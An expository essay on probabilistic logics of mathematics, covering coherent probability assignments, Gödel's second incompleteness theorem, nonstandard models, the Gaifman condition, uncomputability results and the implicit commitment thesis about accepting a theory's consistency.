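# Certainty in axioms and doubt about their consistency in probabilistic logics of mathematics

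## Axioms, consistency and probabilities for mathematical sentences

A probabilistic logic of mathematics assigns a probability to every mathematical sentence, including conjectures, whereas an ordinary proof system proves some sentences, refutes others and leaves the rest open. The subject goes back to papers by Jerzy Łoś in 1955 and Haim Gaifman in 1964. Philosophers such as Hilary Putnam wanted an inductive logic, a formal account of how evidence supports scientific hypotheses, and it had to cover mathematics because those hypotheses use so much of it. Later researchers had the more modest aim of assigning probabilities to the possible outputs of a program that would take too long to run.

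Any such system starts from axioms and must also assign them probabilities. Consider an agent that is certain of the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. They consist of a few rules for zero, successor, addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction. Kurt Gödel announced in 1931 that PA, if it is consistent, does not prove its own consistency. So an agent whose certainties are exactly the theorems of PA is not certain that PA never proves 0 = 1, even though true axioms cannot lead to a false conclusion. It could give PA's consistency a probability of 0.99, or a much lower one. It could also have a different kind of doubt and give the axioms themselves a probability slightly below 1, in case they contradict one another.

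### Theories, proofs and consistency

A *theory* T is a set of axioms that a computer program can list, together with everything that follows from them. The two standing examples are PA and Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC), in which mathematicians can formalise most of mathematics. A *proof* from T is a finite string of symbols, arranged in lines, where each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A program can check whether any string is a proof.

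T is *consistent* if no proof from T ends in a contradiction such as 0 = 1. T is *sound* if everything it proves is true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. ZFC is about sets, so we call it sound if its arithmetical theorems are true. Every sound theory is consistent, because 0 = 1 is false, but a consistent theory can be unsound, as an example below will show.

Consistency is a fact about strings of symbols, while the sentences of PA are about numbers. Gödel connected the two by giving every string a code number. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, a set of lecture notes, gives the standard construction in its chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency*. The relation "x codes a proof from T of the sentence with code y" is computable, so an arithmetical formula can express it, and T correctly proves or refutes that formula for each pair of numbers. "T proves A" can then be written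 as "there is an x that codes a proof of A from T". Con(T) is the arithmetical sentence that no x codes a proof of 0 = 1 from T.

A theory T is *n-consistent* if no proof of a contradiction from T has n or fewer symbols. This is weaker than consistency, and a finite search can settle it because there are only finitely many strings that short. The search may still be infeasible, since an alphabet of 20 symbols yields more than 10^130 strings of length 100. PA and ZFC can reproduce any finite calculation, including this search. So if PA is consistent, it proves that it is 10-consistent, million-consistent, and so on for every particular n, but it does not prove Con(PA), the single sentence that covers all n at once.

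### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

Write □A for the arithmetical sentence "T proves A". Gödel's second theorem concerns a consistent theory T whose axioms a program can recognise, and which is strong enough to construct sentences that refer to their own code numbers. It also requires three conditions on □:

- if T proves A, then T proves □A;
- T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B);
- T proves □A → □□A.

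Under these hypotheses, T does not prove Con(T). PA and ZFC meet all of them, provided they are consistent. For PA, the last condition takes the most work to check, about a dozen pages according to *The Unprovability of Consistency*.

The proof uses self-reference to construct a sentence G that T proves equivalent to not-□G. So T proves G → (□G → 0 = 1). Applying the first condition once and the second twice gives □G → (□□G → □(0 = 1)). Since □G → □□G by the remaining condition, this simplifies to □G → □(0 = 1). The contrapositive is Con(T) → not-□G. Suppose T proved Con(T). Then T would prove not-□G, and hence G. But if T proves G, it also proves □G, so T would be inconsistent.

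The theorem gives no reason to think that PA is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, its own consistency included, so a proof of Con(PA) inside PA would have been worthless as reassurance anyway. The real loss concerns weaker theories. Gödel's teacher-generation had hoped, with David Hilbert, to secure strong theories like ZFC by proving them consistent in some modest theory of finite strings. Whatever PA proves ZFC proves too, so PA cannot prove Con(ZFC) if ZFC is consistent. (Löb's theorem later extended Gödel's result from the sentence 0 = 1 to every sentence A.)

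### Two ways to extend a sound theory

Suppose T is sound. One can then add Con(T) to its axioms, or add not-Con(T), and get a consistent theory either way.

Since T is sound, adding the true sentence Con(T) to it cannot lead to a contradiction. If it did, T would prove not-Con(T), a false sentence of arithmetic, and would not be sound. Adding not-Con(T) to T cannot lead to a contradiction either. If it did, T would prove Con(T), which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

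T + not-Con(T) is consistent but not sound, because its axiom not-Con(T) is false of the ordinary natural numbers. It even proves its own inconsistency, since it has T's inconsistency as an axiom and any contradiction derivable from T is also derivable from a theory that includes T.

By Gödel's completeness theorem, an earlier and separate result, every consistent theory of this kind has a *model*, which is a structure in which all its axioms hold. Let M be a model of PA + not-Con(PA). Some element c of M satisfies the formula "c codes a proof of 0 = 1 from PA". This c is not an ordinary number, because for each ordinary number k, PA proves by calculation that k codes no such proof, and everything PA proves holds in M. PA also proves that the only numbers up to k are 0, 1, …, k, so c is larger than every ordinary number. A structure like M, which begins with a copy of 0, 1, 2, … and continues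 with extra "numbers" beyond them, is called a *nonstandard model* of arithmetic. Repeatedly subtracting 1 from c never gives an ordinary number.

The same reasoning shows that the "proof" that c codes has a nonstandard length. PA proves its own n-consistency for each ordinary n, so M satisfies every one of those sentences, and the "proof" must be longer than any ordinary n. Someone counting its symbols one at a time would never reach the 0 = 1 at the end. M satisfies not-Con(PA) even though PA has no contradiction in the everyday sense.

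### Coherent probability assignments

A probability assignment P gives each sentence A of a formal language a number P(A) from 0 to 1. It is *coherent* if

1. every theorem of logic gets probability 1, and
2. P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B) for all sentences A and B.

Both conditions treat logically equivalent sentences as the same, so "A and B" has the same probability as "B and A". Yuan (2016) states this as a separate condition in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*.

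The familiar rules of probability follow. If A is a theorem of logic, condition 2 becomes P(B) + P(not B) = 1. If A and B cannot both hold, splitting "A or B" according to whether A holds gives P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B). *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) uses this addition rule in place of condition 2, and its definition also requires that all theorems of a theory T get probability 1.

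For a coherent agent, that requirement is equivalent to certainty about the axioms. If A and B each have probability 1, so does "A and B". A proof uses only finitely many axioms, and its conclusion is at least as probable as their conjunction. A coherent agent that is certain of the axioms is therefore certain of every theorem, however long the proof.

Gaifman worked out a second way to picture a coherent assignment. A set of sentences is complete if it contains, for every sentence in the language, either that sentence or its negation. Coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every axiom of T correspond exactly to probability measures over the complete consistent theories that include T. P(A) is the probability that the measure gives to the set of theories containing A. "Theory" has a broader meaning here than usual, because by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem no program can list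 a complete consistent theory that includes PA.

Building a theory at random shows where the measure comes from. We start with the axioms of T and go down a list of all sentences. At each sentence, we toss a biased coin whose chance of heads is the probability of that sentence given the choices made so far. We add the sentence if the coin lands heads and its negation if it lands tails. A choice with probability 0 never comes up, so each finite stage is consistent. The whole collection is then consistent too, since any contradiction would use only finitely many of its sentences. The chance that A is in the finished theory is P(A). Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove the correspondence in both directions for PA.

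Every complete consistent theory has a model, so one can also imagine drawing a model at random. As Yuan puts it for PA, the agent is then uncertain which model is the "true" natural numbers. If an agent assigns probability 1 to each axiom of PA and 0.9 to Con(PA), it gives probability 0.9 to completions of PA + Con(PA) and 0.1 to completions of PA + not-Con(PA). Both kinds exist if PA is sound, so the assignment is coherent. If the agent later accepts Con(PA), it conditions on that sentence, and the models in which PA is inconsistent get probability 0.

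### Why coherence presupposes knowledge of every consequence

Yuan opens by asking what the 10^100th digit of pi is, and observes that most people will assign a probability of about 1/10 to each possible digit. They do so even though the digit is not random and nobody has proved that the digits of pi occur equally often in the long run.

The odds are incoherent for anyone who is certain of PA, even though they look sensible. A program that computes the digit eventually halts, and one can turn the record of its run into a proof from PA. The sentence naming the correct digit is therefore a theorem, so a coherent agent gives it probability 1 and the other nine possibilities 0, even before anyone has run the program. Philosophers call this demand *logical omniscience*. In ordinary probability theory, an agent may not know which machine is inside a box, but it knows at once what any given machine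 will do.

Mercier and colleagues prove that no coherent assignment that is certain of PA is computable. If one were, a program could go through the list of all sentences and add, at each step, either the sentence or its negation, whichever it first found to have positive probability together with the earlier choices. This would compute a complete consistent extension of PA, which Gödel's first theorem rules out. One such assignment is computable in the limit, meaning that a program can print a sequence of guesses that converges to P(A), but the user cannot tell when the guesses are close. Mercier and colleagues judge this to be as useless to a finite reasoner as a probability that arithmetic cannot define at all.

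Garrabrant and colleagues view coherence more favorably. They treat a coherent assignment as the beliefs a reasoner would reach after thinking forever, and they think it fair to require a good reasoner's beliefs to converge to one. They agree that this requirement is too weak by itself, since a program could give a sentence any probabilities until it found a proof, then jump to 1, and still be coherent in the limit. They therefore also put conditions on the beliefs held along the way. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced *logical inductors*, computable reasoners that meet such conditions and whose beliefs converge to a coherent assignment.

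A long enough calculation would settle an agent's doubt about the digit of pi or about the million-consistency of PA. But if PA is sound, it neither proves nor refutes Con(PA), so even working through every consequence of PA would not settle the agent's doubt about Con(PA).

### Four quantities

When someone asks how confident an agent is in T, at least four different numbers could be the answer.

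The agent assigns some probability to *the axioms of T as sentences*. PA and ZFC have infinitely many axioms, so this probability is the limit of P(the first k axioms all hold) as k grows. In the measure picture, it is the weight of the complete theories that contain every axiom. An agent that is 99 per cent sure of each axiom can be much less sure that they all hold.

The probability that *T is true of the ordinary numbers* is a separate quantity. An agent can be certain of every axiom of PA and still put weight on completions that are false of the ordinary numbers, because nonstandard models satisfy the axioms too. The claim "everything T proves is true" also has no direct translation into the language of arithmetic, because by Alfred Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth, no arithmetical formula picks out the true sentences of arithmetic. The agent needs a richer language, such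 as that of set theory, to assign the claim a probability.

*Con(T)* can be expressed in the language of arithmetic, and for a sound T the axioms do not determine its probability. For example, a coherent agent that is certain of PA may give Con(PA) any probability from 0 to 1.

The last probability is that *a search of a given length finds a contradiction*. For an exhaustive search through all strings of up to n symbols, this is 1 − P(T is n-consistent). If PA is consistent, a coherent agent that is certain of PA sets this probability to 0 for every n, even if it gives Con(PA) a probability of only 0.9. An agent with limited computing power may reasonably set it above 0 and lower it as longer searches find no contradiction.

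Some of these numbers constrain one another. A theory that is true of the ordinary numbers is consistent, and a consistent theory is n-consistent for every n, so for a coherent agent

P(T is true of the ordinary numbers) ≤ P(Con(T)) ≤ P(T is n-consistent).

The probability of the axioms has no fixed place in this chain. It can be 1 while P(Con(T)) is 0.9, as with the agent above, or 0 while P(Con(T)) is 1. For the second case, let T be PA + not-Con(PA), and consider someone who is certain that PA is sound. They reject the axiom not-Con(PA), so they give probability 0 to the axioms taken together. But they know from Gödel's theorem that T is consistent, so they expect no search of any length to find a contradiction in it.

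## Being certain of the axioms while doubting that they are consistent

A coherent agent can be certain of PA and still give Con(PA) any probability from 0 to 1. The proof is short and works for every sound theory T. It also shows what the agent is unsure about, which is unrelated to whether anybody will ever derive 0 = 1.

### Mixing two completions

If T is sound, then T + Con(T) and T + not-Con(T) are both consistent, so each has a completion, meaning a complete consistent theory that includes it. Let C₁ be a completion of T + Con(T) and C₂ a completion of T + not-Con(T).

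Define P₁ as the assignment that gives 1 to every sentence in C₁ and 0 to every other sentence. It is coherent. If A is in C₁, then so is exactly one of "A and B" and "A and not B", and if A is not in C₁, then neither of them is. Define P₂ from C₂ in the same way. Now pick any q from 0 to 1 and set

P(A) = q · P₁(A) + (1 − q) · P₂(A).

P is coherent as well. A theorem of logic gets q + (1 − q) = 1, and since the addition rule holds for P₁ and for P₂, it holds for their weighted average. With q = 0.99 the values come out like this:

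| Sentence | P₁ | P₂ | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each axiom of T | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| T is million-consistent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Con(T) | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Some x codes a proof of 0 = 1 from T | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |

With only two completions, every sentence gets probability 0, 0.01, 0.99 or 1, which is an odd restriction for an open question such as the twin prime conjecture. We can avoid this by letting P₁ be any coherent assignment that is certain of T + Con(T), and P₂ any coherent assignment that is certain of T + not-Con(T). Each can spread its probability over any number of completions without changing the calculation. Every coherent assignment that is certain of T and gives Con(T) a probability strictly between 0 and 1 has this form, because conditioning it on Con(T) yields P₁ and conditioning it on not-Con(T) yields P₂.

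The construction needs more than a consistent theory. The theory PA + not-Con(PA) is consistent if PA is, but it proves its own inconsistency. A coherent agent that is certain of this theory must therefore wrongly assign probability 0 to the theory's consistency.

Even if q is raised to 1, the agent can still doubt that its axioms are consistent. An agent that becomes certain of Con(T) is certain of T + Con(T), which is also a sound theory. The same construction therefore applies, and the agent may give the consistency of T + Con(T) a probability of 0.99.

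### What the remaining hundredth stands for

For each ordinary number n, T proves its own n-consistency, so the agent expects no search of any length to find a contradiction in T. The 0.01 is therefore not the probability that somebody will some day find one.

Bets illustrate the difference. Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if someone exhibits a contradiction in T of at most n symbols. The agent would pay nothing for this ticket, however large n is, but it would pay one cent for a ticket that pays one dollar if not-Con(T) is true. Nobody could claim that dollar by showing a proof, because the only "proofs" of a contradiction that the agent considers possible are the ones of nonstandard length that exist in models of T + not-Con(T).

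The measure over models obeys *countable additivity*, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens, although these probabilities appear to violate it. If there is a 0.01 chance that a shortest contradiction exists, it seems that the chances that it has length 1, 2, 3 and so on should add up to 0.01, but here they are all 0. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) derives the measure's countable additivity from the compactness theorem, according to which an infinite set of sentences has a model if each of its finite subsets has one.

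So the measure is valid, and the mismatch is between the sentence Con(T) and an infinite list of sentences: T is 1-consistent, T is 2-consistent, and so on for every ordinary n. The models of T that satisfy the whole list have total weight 1. Con(T) holds in some of these models, with total weight 0.99, and fails in the others.

One consequence is that the agent cannot learn from experience. Suppose mathematicians search through all strings of up to n symbols and find no contradiction. By the definition of conditional probability,

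P(Con(T) given that T is n-consistent) = P(Con(T)) / P(T is n-consistent) = 0.99 / 1 = 0.99.

The agent was already certain that a century of work in PA would produce no contradiction, so the absence of one does not change its probability that PA is consistent.

### Doubt that could come true

If T is in fact inconsistent, no coherent assignment can give every axiom of T probability 1. A proof of 0 = 1 uses only finitely many axioms, and their conjunction is contradictory, so it has probability 0. But a coherent agent that was certain of each of those axioms would give their conjunction probability 1.

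An agent also cannot be nearly certain of every axiom when a contradiction follows from only a few of them. The agent's *doubt* about A is 1 − P(A). If k axioms together imply a contradiction, at least one of them must be false. The probability that at least one is false is no greater than the sum of the doubts, so the doubts add up to at least 1, and some axiom has a doubt of at least 1/k. If the contradiction comes from ten axioms, one of them has probability 0.9 or less.

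Gottlob Frege built his arithmetic on a principle about sets from which Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction in 1902. The principle implies that there is a set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Pure logic refutes this claim in a few lines, so a coherent agent would have given it probability 0 even before Russell found the contradiction.

A logically omniscient agent therefore cannot worry that PA might turn out to be inconsistent, as Frege's system did. *Logical Induction* describes the difficulty in terms of implication: if A implies B, a coherent agent must be at least as sure of B as of A, even if nobody has yet worked out the implication.

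A realistic doubter has to break the rule. Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.004 to PA having a contradiction of at most a million symbols and 0.006 to its having only longer ones, which leaves 0.99 for consistency. If the agent then learns that no contradiction has a million symbols or fewer, it can condition as usual and raise its probability of consistency to 0.99 / 0.996, or about 0.994. One would expect a sensible person to respond to a failed search this way. But if PA is consistent, the initial 0.004 was incoherent for anyone certain of arithmetic.

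Researchers have proposed several ways to relax coherence. According to *Logical Induction*, Ian Hacking suggested in 1967 that the rule about implications should bind an agent only once it has proved the implication. Abram Demski's 2012 proposal, as Garrabrant and colleagues describe it, requires certainty only about theorems with proofs up to some length. Mercier and colleagues suggest using "impossible worlds", sets of sentences that may contradict one another. The agent would still have to accept B once it had learned both A and "A implies B", but it would not have to know every theorem of PA in advance. None of these proposals alone determines whether the 0.004 should have been 0.4.

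### The Gaifman condition

The agent that gave Con(T) a probability of 0.99 was certain of every instance of a general claim while doubting the claim. One can simply forbid this. Gaifman's paper of 1964 contains the condition that now bears his name (Dana Scott and Peter Krauss attached it two years later). An assignment satisfies the *Gaifman condition* if, for every formula A(n),

P(for all n, A(n)) = the limit, as n grows, of P(A(0) and A(1) and … and A(n)).

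The right-hand side uses names for numbers. The language of arithmetic has a name for each ordinary number n, called a *numeral*, which is the symbol 0 with n successor symbols in front. Numbers have other names too, such as 3 + 5 and 2 × 4 for 8, but Hutter and colleagues note that one name for each number is enough.

The condition is natural if one thinks of the world as a sequence of named things. "All swans are white" then means only that each swan in the sequence is white. Mercier and colleagues prove that anyone who allows only models in which everything has a name implicitly accepts the condition.

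It also makes learning possible. Since "all swans are white" implies that the first n are, its probability after n white swans is

P(all swans are white) / P(the first n swans are white).

Suppose the numerator is 0.2. If the denominator falls towards 0.2 as n grows, as the Gaifman condition requires, the agent's confidence approaches certainty. If the denominator falls only to 0.25, the agent's confidence never exceeds 0.8, no matter how many white swans it sees. Hutter and colleagues show that an agent can learn a universal hypothesis in this way exactly when the numerator is positive and the denominator tends to it.

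Hutter and colleagues prove that an assignment satisfies the condition exactly when it gives total weight 0 to the models in which some formula holds of every named number but fails of some other element. The models of T + not-Con(T) are of this kind, because the formula "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1" holds of every named number but fails of some nonstandard element.

### From the Gaifman condition to all arithmetical truths

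The condition lets the agent learn about swans from observation. In arithmetic its effect is much stronger, because the agent already knows the instances. Mercier and colleagues prove that a coherent assignment that is certain of PA and satisfies the condition gives probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one.

The proof is by induction on the number of quantifiers ("for all x" and "there is an x"). Every sentence is logically equivalent to one with all its quantifiers at the front, and a coherent assignment gives equivalent sentences the same probability, so the proof only needs to cover sentences in that form.

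1. A sentence without quantifiers, such as 2 + 2 = 4 or a combination of such equations, is a matter of calculation. PA proves it if it is true and refutes it if it is false, so it gets 1 or 0 accordingly.

2. Assume that the claim holds for all sentences with k quantifiers, and take a sentence "for all x, B(x)" with k + 1. Each instance B(n) has k quantifiers. If the whole sentence is true, every instance is true and has probability 1. Every finite conjunction of instances then has probability 1 as well, and so does the limit. If the sentence is false, some instance B(m) is false and has probability 0. All conjunctions from B(m) onwards have probability 0, and the limit is 0. By the Gaifman condition, the sentence itself gets the limit.

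3. The remaining case is "there is an x such that B(x)". This is the negation of "for all x, not B(x)", and "not B(n)" is equivalent to a sentence with k quantifiers. Step 2 settles the universal sentence, and the negation gets the opposite value.

Con(T) is the sentence "for all x, x does not code a proof of 0 = 1 from T". If T is consistent, an agent that satisfies the condition and knows how to calculate is therefore certain of Con(T), which rules out the mixture with q = 0.99. The agent need not be certain of T itself. For example, if ZFC is consistent, the agent will be certain of Con(ZFC) even if it doubts the axioms of set theory.

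The proof did not use the induction principle of PA either, since it used PA only for the calculations in step 1. An agent that is certain of the results of finite calculations and obeys the Gaifman condition is therefore also certain of the rest of PA, because the axioms of PA are true sentences of arithmetic.

Hutter and colleagues consider a principle, named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, that an agent should give probability 0 only to what is impossible. In its strong form, it requires a positive probability for every sentence that has a model. This conflicts with the Gaifman condition, because not-Con(PA) is true in some models that obey the rules of arithmetic but must still get probability 0. Hutter and colleagues therefore adopt a weaker form that covers only sentences with a model of the permitted kind. They list these sentences, choose a permitted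 model for each, and give the i-th model weight 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1, so they define an assignment that satisfies both the weaker principle and the Gaifman condition.

No program can produce this list. The rules of arithmetic together with a further arithmetical sentence A have a permitted model exactly when A is true, so the list would reveal every truth of arithmetic. Mercier and colleagues show more generally that no arithmetical formula can define approximations to P of every precision. Suppose one did, giving for each sentence A and each k a fraction within 2⁻ᵏ of P(A). We could then write a formula that holds of A exactly when, for every k, the k-th approximation is within 2⁻ᵏ of 1. This formula would hold of exactly the true sentences, which is impossible by Tarski's theorem. Arithmetic can define everything that a program can compute or approach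 through a converging sequence of guesses, so no program can compute P or approach it in this way.

Gaifman and Marc Snir knew of this problem when they developed the approach in 1982. Their framework adds empirical predicates, such as "the n-th swan is white", to arithmetic. The probabilities of simple empirical sentences then determine those of all other sentences, so they proposed calling an assignment definable if arithmetic can define it on the simple ones. Mercier and colleagues object that these simple sentences contain no arithmetic apart from the numerals. Scientists wanted arithmetic in the language so that they could state mathematical hypotheses, and the probabilities of those hypotheses still cannot be obtained. The objection seems right to the extent that one wants to use the probabilities, not just know that they exist.

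### Why no program can compute a coherent assignment

Dropping the Gaifman condition restores the freedom to doubt Con(T), but the result of Mercier and colleagues that no coherent assignment certain of PA is computable still applies. A second proof of it, which rules out rough approximations as well, uses a fact about provable and refutable sentences. (A sentence is refutable if the theory proves its negation.)

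If PA is consistent, no program that always halts can answer "yes" to every sentence that PA proves and "no" to every sentence that PA refutes, even if it may give either answer to sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026), which concerns the limits of question-answering systems, attributes this result to Raymond Smullyan.

To see why, suppose D were such a program. By Gödel's self-reference, there is a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to "D answers no to S". D halts on S, so it answers either "yes" or "no". If D answers "no", PA proves that it does, because the program's run can be checked step by step in PA. PA therefore proves S, and D should have answered "yes". If D answers "yes", PA likewise proves that D does not answer "no". PA therefore refutes S, and D should have answered "no". Both cases contradict the assumption,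 so D cannot exist.

Now suppose that a program could compute, to any desired accuracy, a coherent assignment P that is certain of PA. A second program could then take a sentence A, compute P(A) to within 1/4, and answer "yes" if the result is at least 1/2 and "no" otherwise. Provable sentences have probability 1, so their computed value is at least 3/4, and refutable sentences have probability 0, so theirs is at most 1/4. The second program would do what D was supposed to do, so P is not computable.

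The argument works under a much weaker assumption than coherence. It shows that no computable assignment gives every theorem of PA a probability above one half and every refutable sentence a probability below one half, so an agent cannot avoid the result by rounding its probabilities or by having only 99 per cent confidence in theorems. A coherent agent cannot avoid it by doubting PA either. Finitely many theorems of PA are enough for every calculation, including the ones in the proof above. Let Q be their conjunction. If P were coherent and computable and gave Q a probability of even one in a million, then P(A and Q) / P(Q) would be a computable coherent assignment that was certain of Q. The same argument with Q in place of PA shows that no such assignment exists.

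Some weaker theories do not have this problem. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* gives the example of Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication. A program can decide every sentence in its language, so a coherent assignment that gives its axioms probability 1 is computable. But the axioms settle every sentence, so they fix every probability at 0 or 1. The language also cannot express claims about proofs, such as Con(PA).

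For PA, the probabilities can at best be computed in the limit, and the mixture with q = 0.99 allows this. The procedure, which Mercier and colleagues trace to a 1960 observation by Solomon Feferman, goes through a list of all sentences and adds each one unless the theory built so far refutes it. A program cannot determine whether a refutation exists, but at stage s it can search for refutations of up to s symbols and revise its choices when it finds one. The choice for each sentence changes only finitely often. Running the procedure from PA + Con(PA) and from PA + not-Con(PA), and weighting the results by 0.99 and 0.01 respectively, gives a sequence of guesses that converges to the mixture.

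Restoring even a small part of the Gaifman condition makes convergent guesses impossible again. *Logical Induction* reports that even if the condition is imposed only on claims like Con(T), whose instances a program can check one by one, no computable sequence of guesses can both satisfy it and converge to a coherent assignment. So an agent whose computable guesses converge to coherent beliefs must remain less than certain of some true universal claims of this kind.

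### Doubt about infinitely many axioms

The other kind of doubt concerns the axioms themselves. Suppose an agent is 99.9 per cent sure of each axiom of PA or ZFC, and its doubts are independent. The probability that the first k axioms all hold is then 0.999ᵏ, which drops below one half at 693 axioms, is about 0.37 at a thousand, and is less than 0.00005 at ten thousand. Both theories have infinitely many axioms, and no finite list can replace either of them, so the agent gives the theory as a whole probability 0.

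But independence is a poor description of doubts about PA's axioms. Almost all of these axioms are instances of induction applied to different formulas, and people who distrust induction do so for reasons that affect many instances at once. In the extreme case, where the doubts overlap completely, the agent gives probability 0.999 to all the axioms holding and 0.001 to all of them failing. The doubt about each axiom is still 0.001, but the joint probability is now 0.999, so the doubts about single axioms do not determine the doubt about the theory.

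An agent's doubts about the individual axioms limit its doubt about the whole theory. The probability that at least one of the first k axioms fails is at most the sum of the agent's doubts about them, whether or not the doubts are independent. If its doubts about all the axioms add up to at most e, then the first k axioms hold with probability at least 1 − e for every k, and so does the entire list. For example, the agent can doubt the i-th axiom by e/2ⁱ. With e = 0.001, it doubts the first axiom by 0.0005, the second by 0.00025, and so on, and it assigns the theory a probability of at least 0.999.

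A finite sum of doubts guarantees a positive joint probability, but the joint probability can also be positive when the sum is infinite. If each axiom has a doubt of 0.001 and the doubts overlap completely, they add up to infinity, and the theory still has probability 0.999. The sum also depends on how one writes the axioms. One can replace the list A₁, A₂, A₃ … with the equivalent list A₁, "A₁ and A₂", "A₁ and A₂ and A₃" and so on. The doubts then rise towards the doubt about the whole theory, so their sum is infinite unless the agent has no doubt at all. The probabilities of the growing conjunctions have the same limit for both lists, which makes this limit the better measure of confidence in a theory. *Logical Induction* requires the limit to be positive for every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, a property called uniform non-dogmatism.

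By countable additivity, this limit equals the probability of the set of completions that contain every axiom, so the Gaifman condition is not needed to take it.

By the same sums, a theorem proved from twenty axioms, each with a doubt of 0.001, has a probability of at least 0.98. The sums also limit what a coherent agent can mean by reserving some probability in case the axioms contradict one another. If the whole list has a positive probability, then some completion contains every axiom, so the axioms are consistent. If the agent gives PA as a whole a probability of 0.999, the other 0.001 belongs to completions in which some axiom of PA, such as an instance of induction, is false. If the agent is also certain of the results of finite calculations, it still gives probability 0 to finding a contradiction in PA by a proof of any given length.

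## Whether accepting a theory commits one to its consistency

The rules of probability allow an agent to be certain of PA and only 99 per cent sure of Con(PA), but many logicians would find such an agent strange. Someone who sincerely accepts the axioms of PA and proves theorems from them seems to rely on PA not to prove 0 = 1, even if they have never thought about its consistency.

According to the *thesis of implicit commitment*, whoever accepts a theory T is thereby committed to certain sentences that T does not prove. The standard example is Con(T). Defenders usually include the *soundness schema*, which consists of all sentences of the form "if T proves A, then A" (proof theorists call it local reflection). With 0 = 1 in place of A, this becomes "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", which is equivalent to Con(T). So if T is consistent, it cannot prove the whole schema. A stronger *uniform*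 schema consists of all sentences of the form "for every number n, if T proves A(n), then A(n)", where A(n) is a formula.

### Feferman's progressions

In *Reflection in the Mathematical Sciences*, Horsten traces the idea that accepting a theory commits one to its consistency to Gödel, who remarked in 1951 that anyone who perceives with certainty that some axioms are correct perceives their consistency with the same certainty. Such a person knows something that the axioms do not prove. Alan Turing had already studied what happens when one repeatedly adds consistency statements to a theory.

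In 1962 Feferman built *progressions* of theories on the uniform schema. One starts with PA and adds its uniform schema. The resulting theory is stronger and has its own uniform schema, which one adds next, and so on. After infinitely many steps, one collects everything added so far and continues. Feferman wrote that the new axioms at each step express "a certain trust" in the old ones, and he later wrote that one ought to accept them "on the same fundamental grounds". Horsten thinks people have overlooked how bold this claim is. The new axioms do not follow from the old ones, and one would normally expect to need a further reason to accept them.

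What the trust consists in also matters. Neil Tennant suggested that someone who adopts the schema merely expresses a willingness to assert whatever T proves. Jeffrey Ketland replied that this willingness corresponds to a rule that lets you assert A once you have proved "T proves A". Adding this rule to PA yields no new theorems, because if PA is sound and proves "PA proves A", then A is already a theorem of PA. The schema is stronger because it also covers sentences that nobody has proved or ever will.

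### Arguments from truth and from certainty

The most familiar argument for the schema uses the concept of truth. The axioms of PA are true, and the rules of logic lead from truths to truths. By induction on the length of proofs, everything PA proves is true. Since 0 = 1 is not true, PA does not prove it, and so PA is consistent. Brauer (2022), in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis*, objects that this argument is about someone who accepts PA together with a theory of truth, not PA alone. Such a person is explicitly committed to Con(PA), but we then have to ask why they should accept the theory of truth.

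Deflationists hold that truth is only a linguistic device, and start from sentences such as "'2 + 2 = 4' is true if and only if 2 + 2 = 4". These sentences do not imply general laws, such as that a conjunction is true exactly when both of its parts are. *Reflecting on believability* notes that adding uniform soundness schemas yields these laws. De Coster (2021), in *Axiomatic truth theories and reflection principles*, describes a recent deflationist defence that appeals to implicit commitment to obtain the laws in this way. A deflationist who takes this route cannot then justify the schemas by the laws of truth. Cezary Cieśliński has looked for a justification based on what is believable instead of what is true.

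Brauer's argument also avoids the notion of truth. He calls a sentence *mathematically certain* for someone who has no mathematical reason to doubt it. Philosophical worries about whether numbers exist do not count. His first premise is that it is certain that if A is provable from the axioms and the axioms hold, then A holds. His second is that anyone who is certain of B, and certain that B implies C, is certain of C. It follows that anyone certain of the axioms of T is certain of every sentence in T's soundness schema. Brauer's example is Robinson arithmetic, which has only the simplest axioms about addition, multiplication and order but is still strong enough for Gödel's theorems to apply.

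Coherence requires the 0.99 agent, which mixes completions of PA + Con(PA) and PA + not-Con(PA) in the ratio 99 to 1, to obey the premise about implication, so it must violate the other premise. The violation comes from the nonstandard "proof" of 0 = 1 in models of PA + not-Con(PA). PA proves the consistency of any finite set of its own axioms, so this "proof" must use "axioms" of nonstandard length, which nobody could write down. The agent is certain of each axiom of PA, but not of a general statement that also covers the nonstandard ones.

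Brauer requires the believer to grasp induction as a schema and to be disposed to accept every instance. A defender of the thesis can say that a person with this disposition already has a general belief about the axioms, which the 0.99 agent lacks. Most mathematicians do seem to believe the axioms in this way, but one cannot infer how they hold their beliefs from the probabilities of the axioms.

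If Brauer is right, nobody can be mathematically certain that some computer-generated list of axioms captures exactly the sentences that are mathematically certain. Anyone who was certain of this could also be certain that the list is consistent, which the list does not imply, so the list would leave out something certain.

### The step from every instance to the general claim

In *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, Łełyk and Nicolai (2023) restate their earlier theorem that the uniform schema follows from two modest-looking principles about commitment.

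- *Invariance*: if a very weak theory of arithmetic can show how to convert proofs from T′ into proofs from T, then whatever T′ commits one to, T does too.
- *Generalisation* (their name for it is Reflection): if the weak theory proves that A(n) is an axiom of T for every n, then T commits one to "for all n, A(n)".

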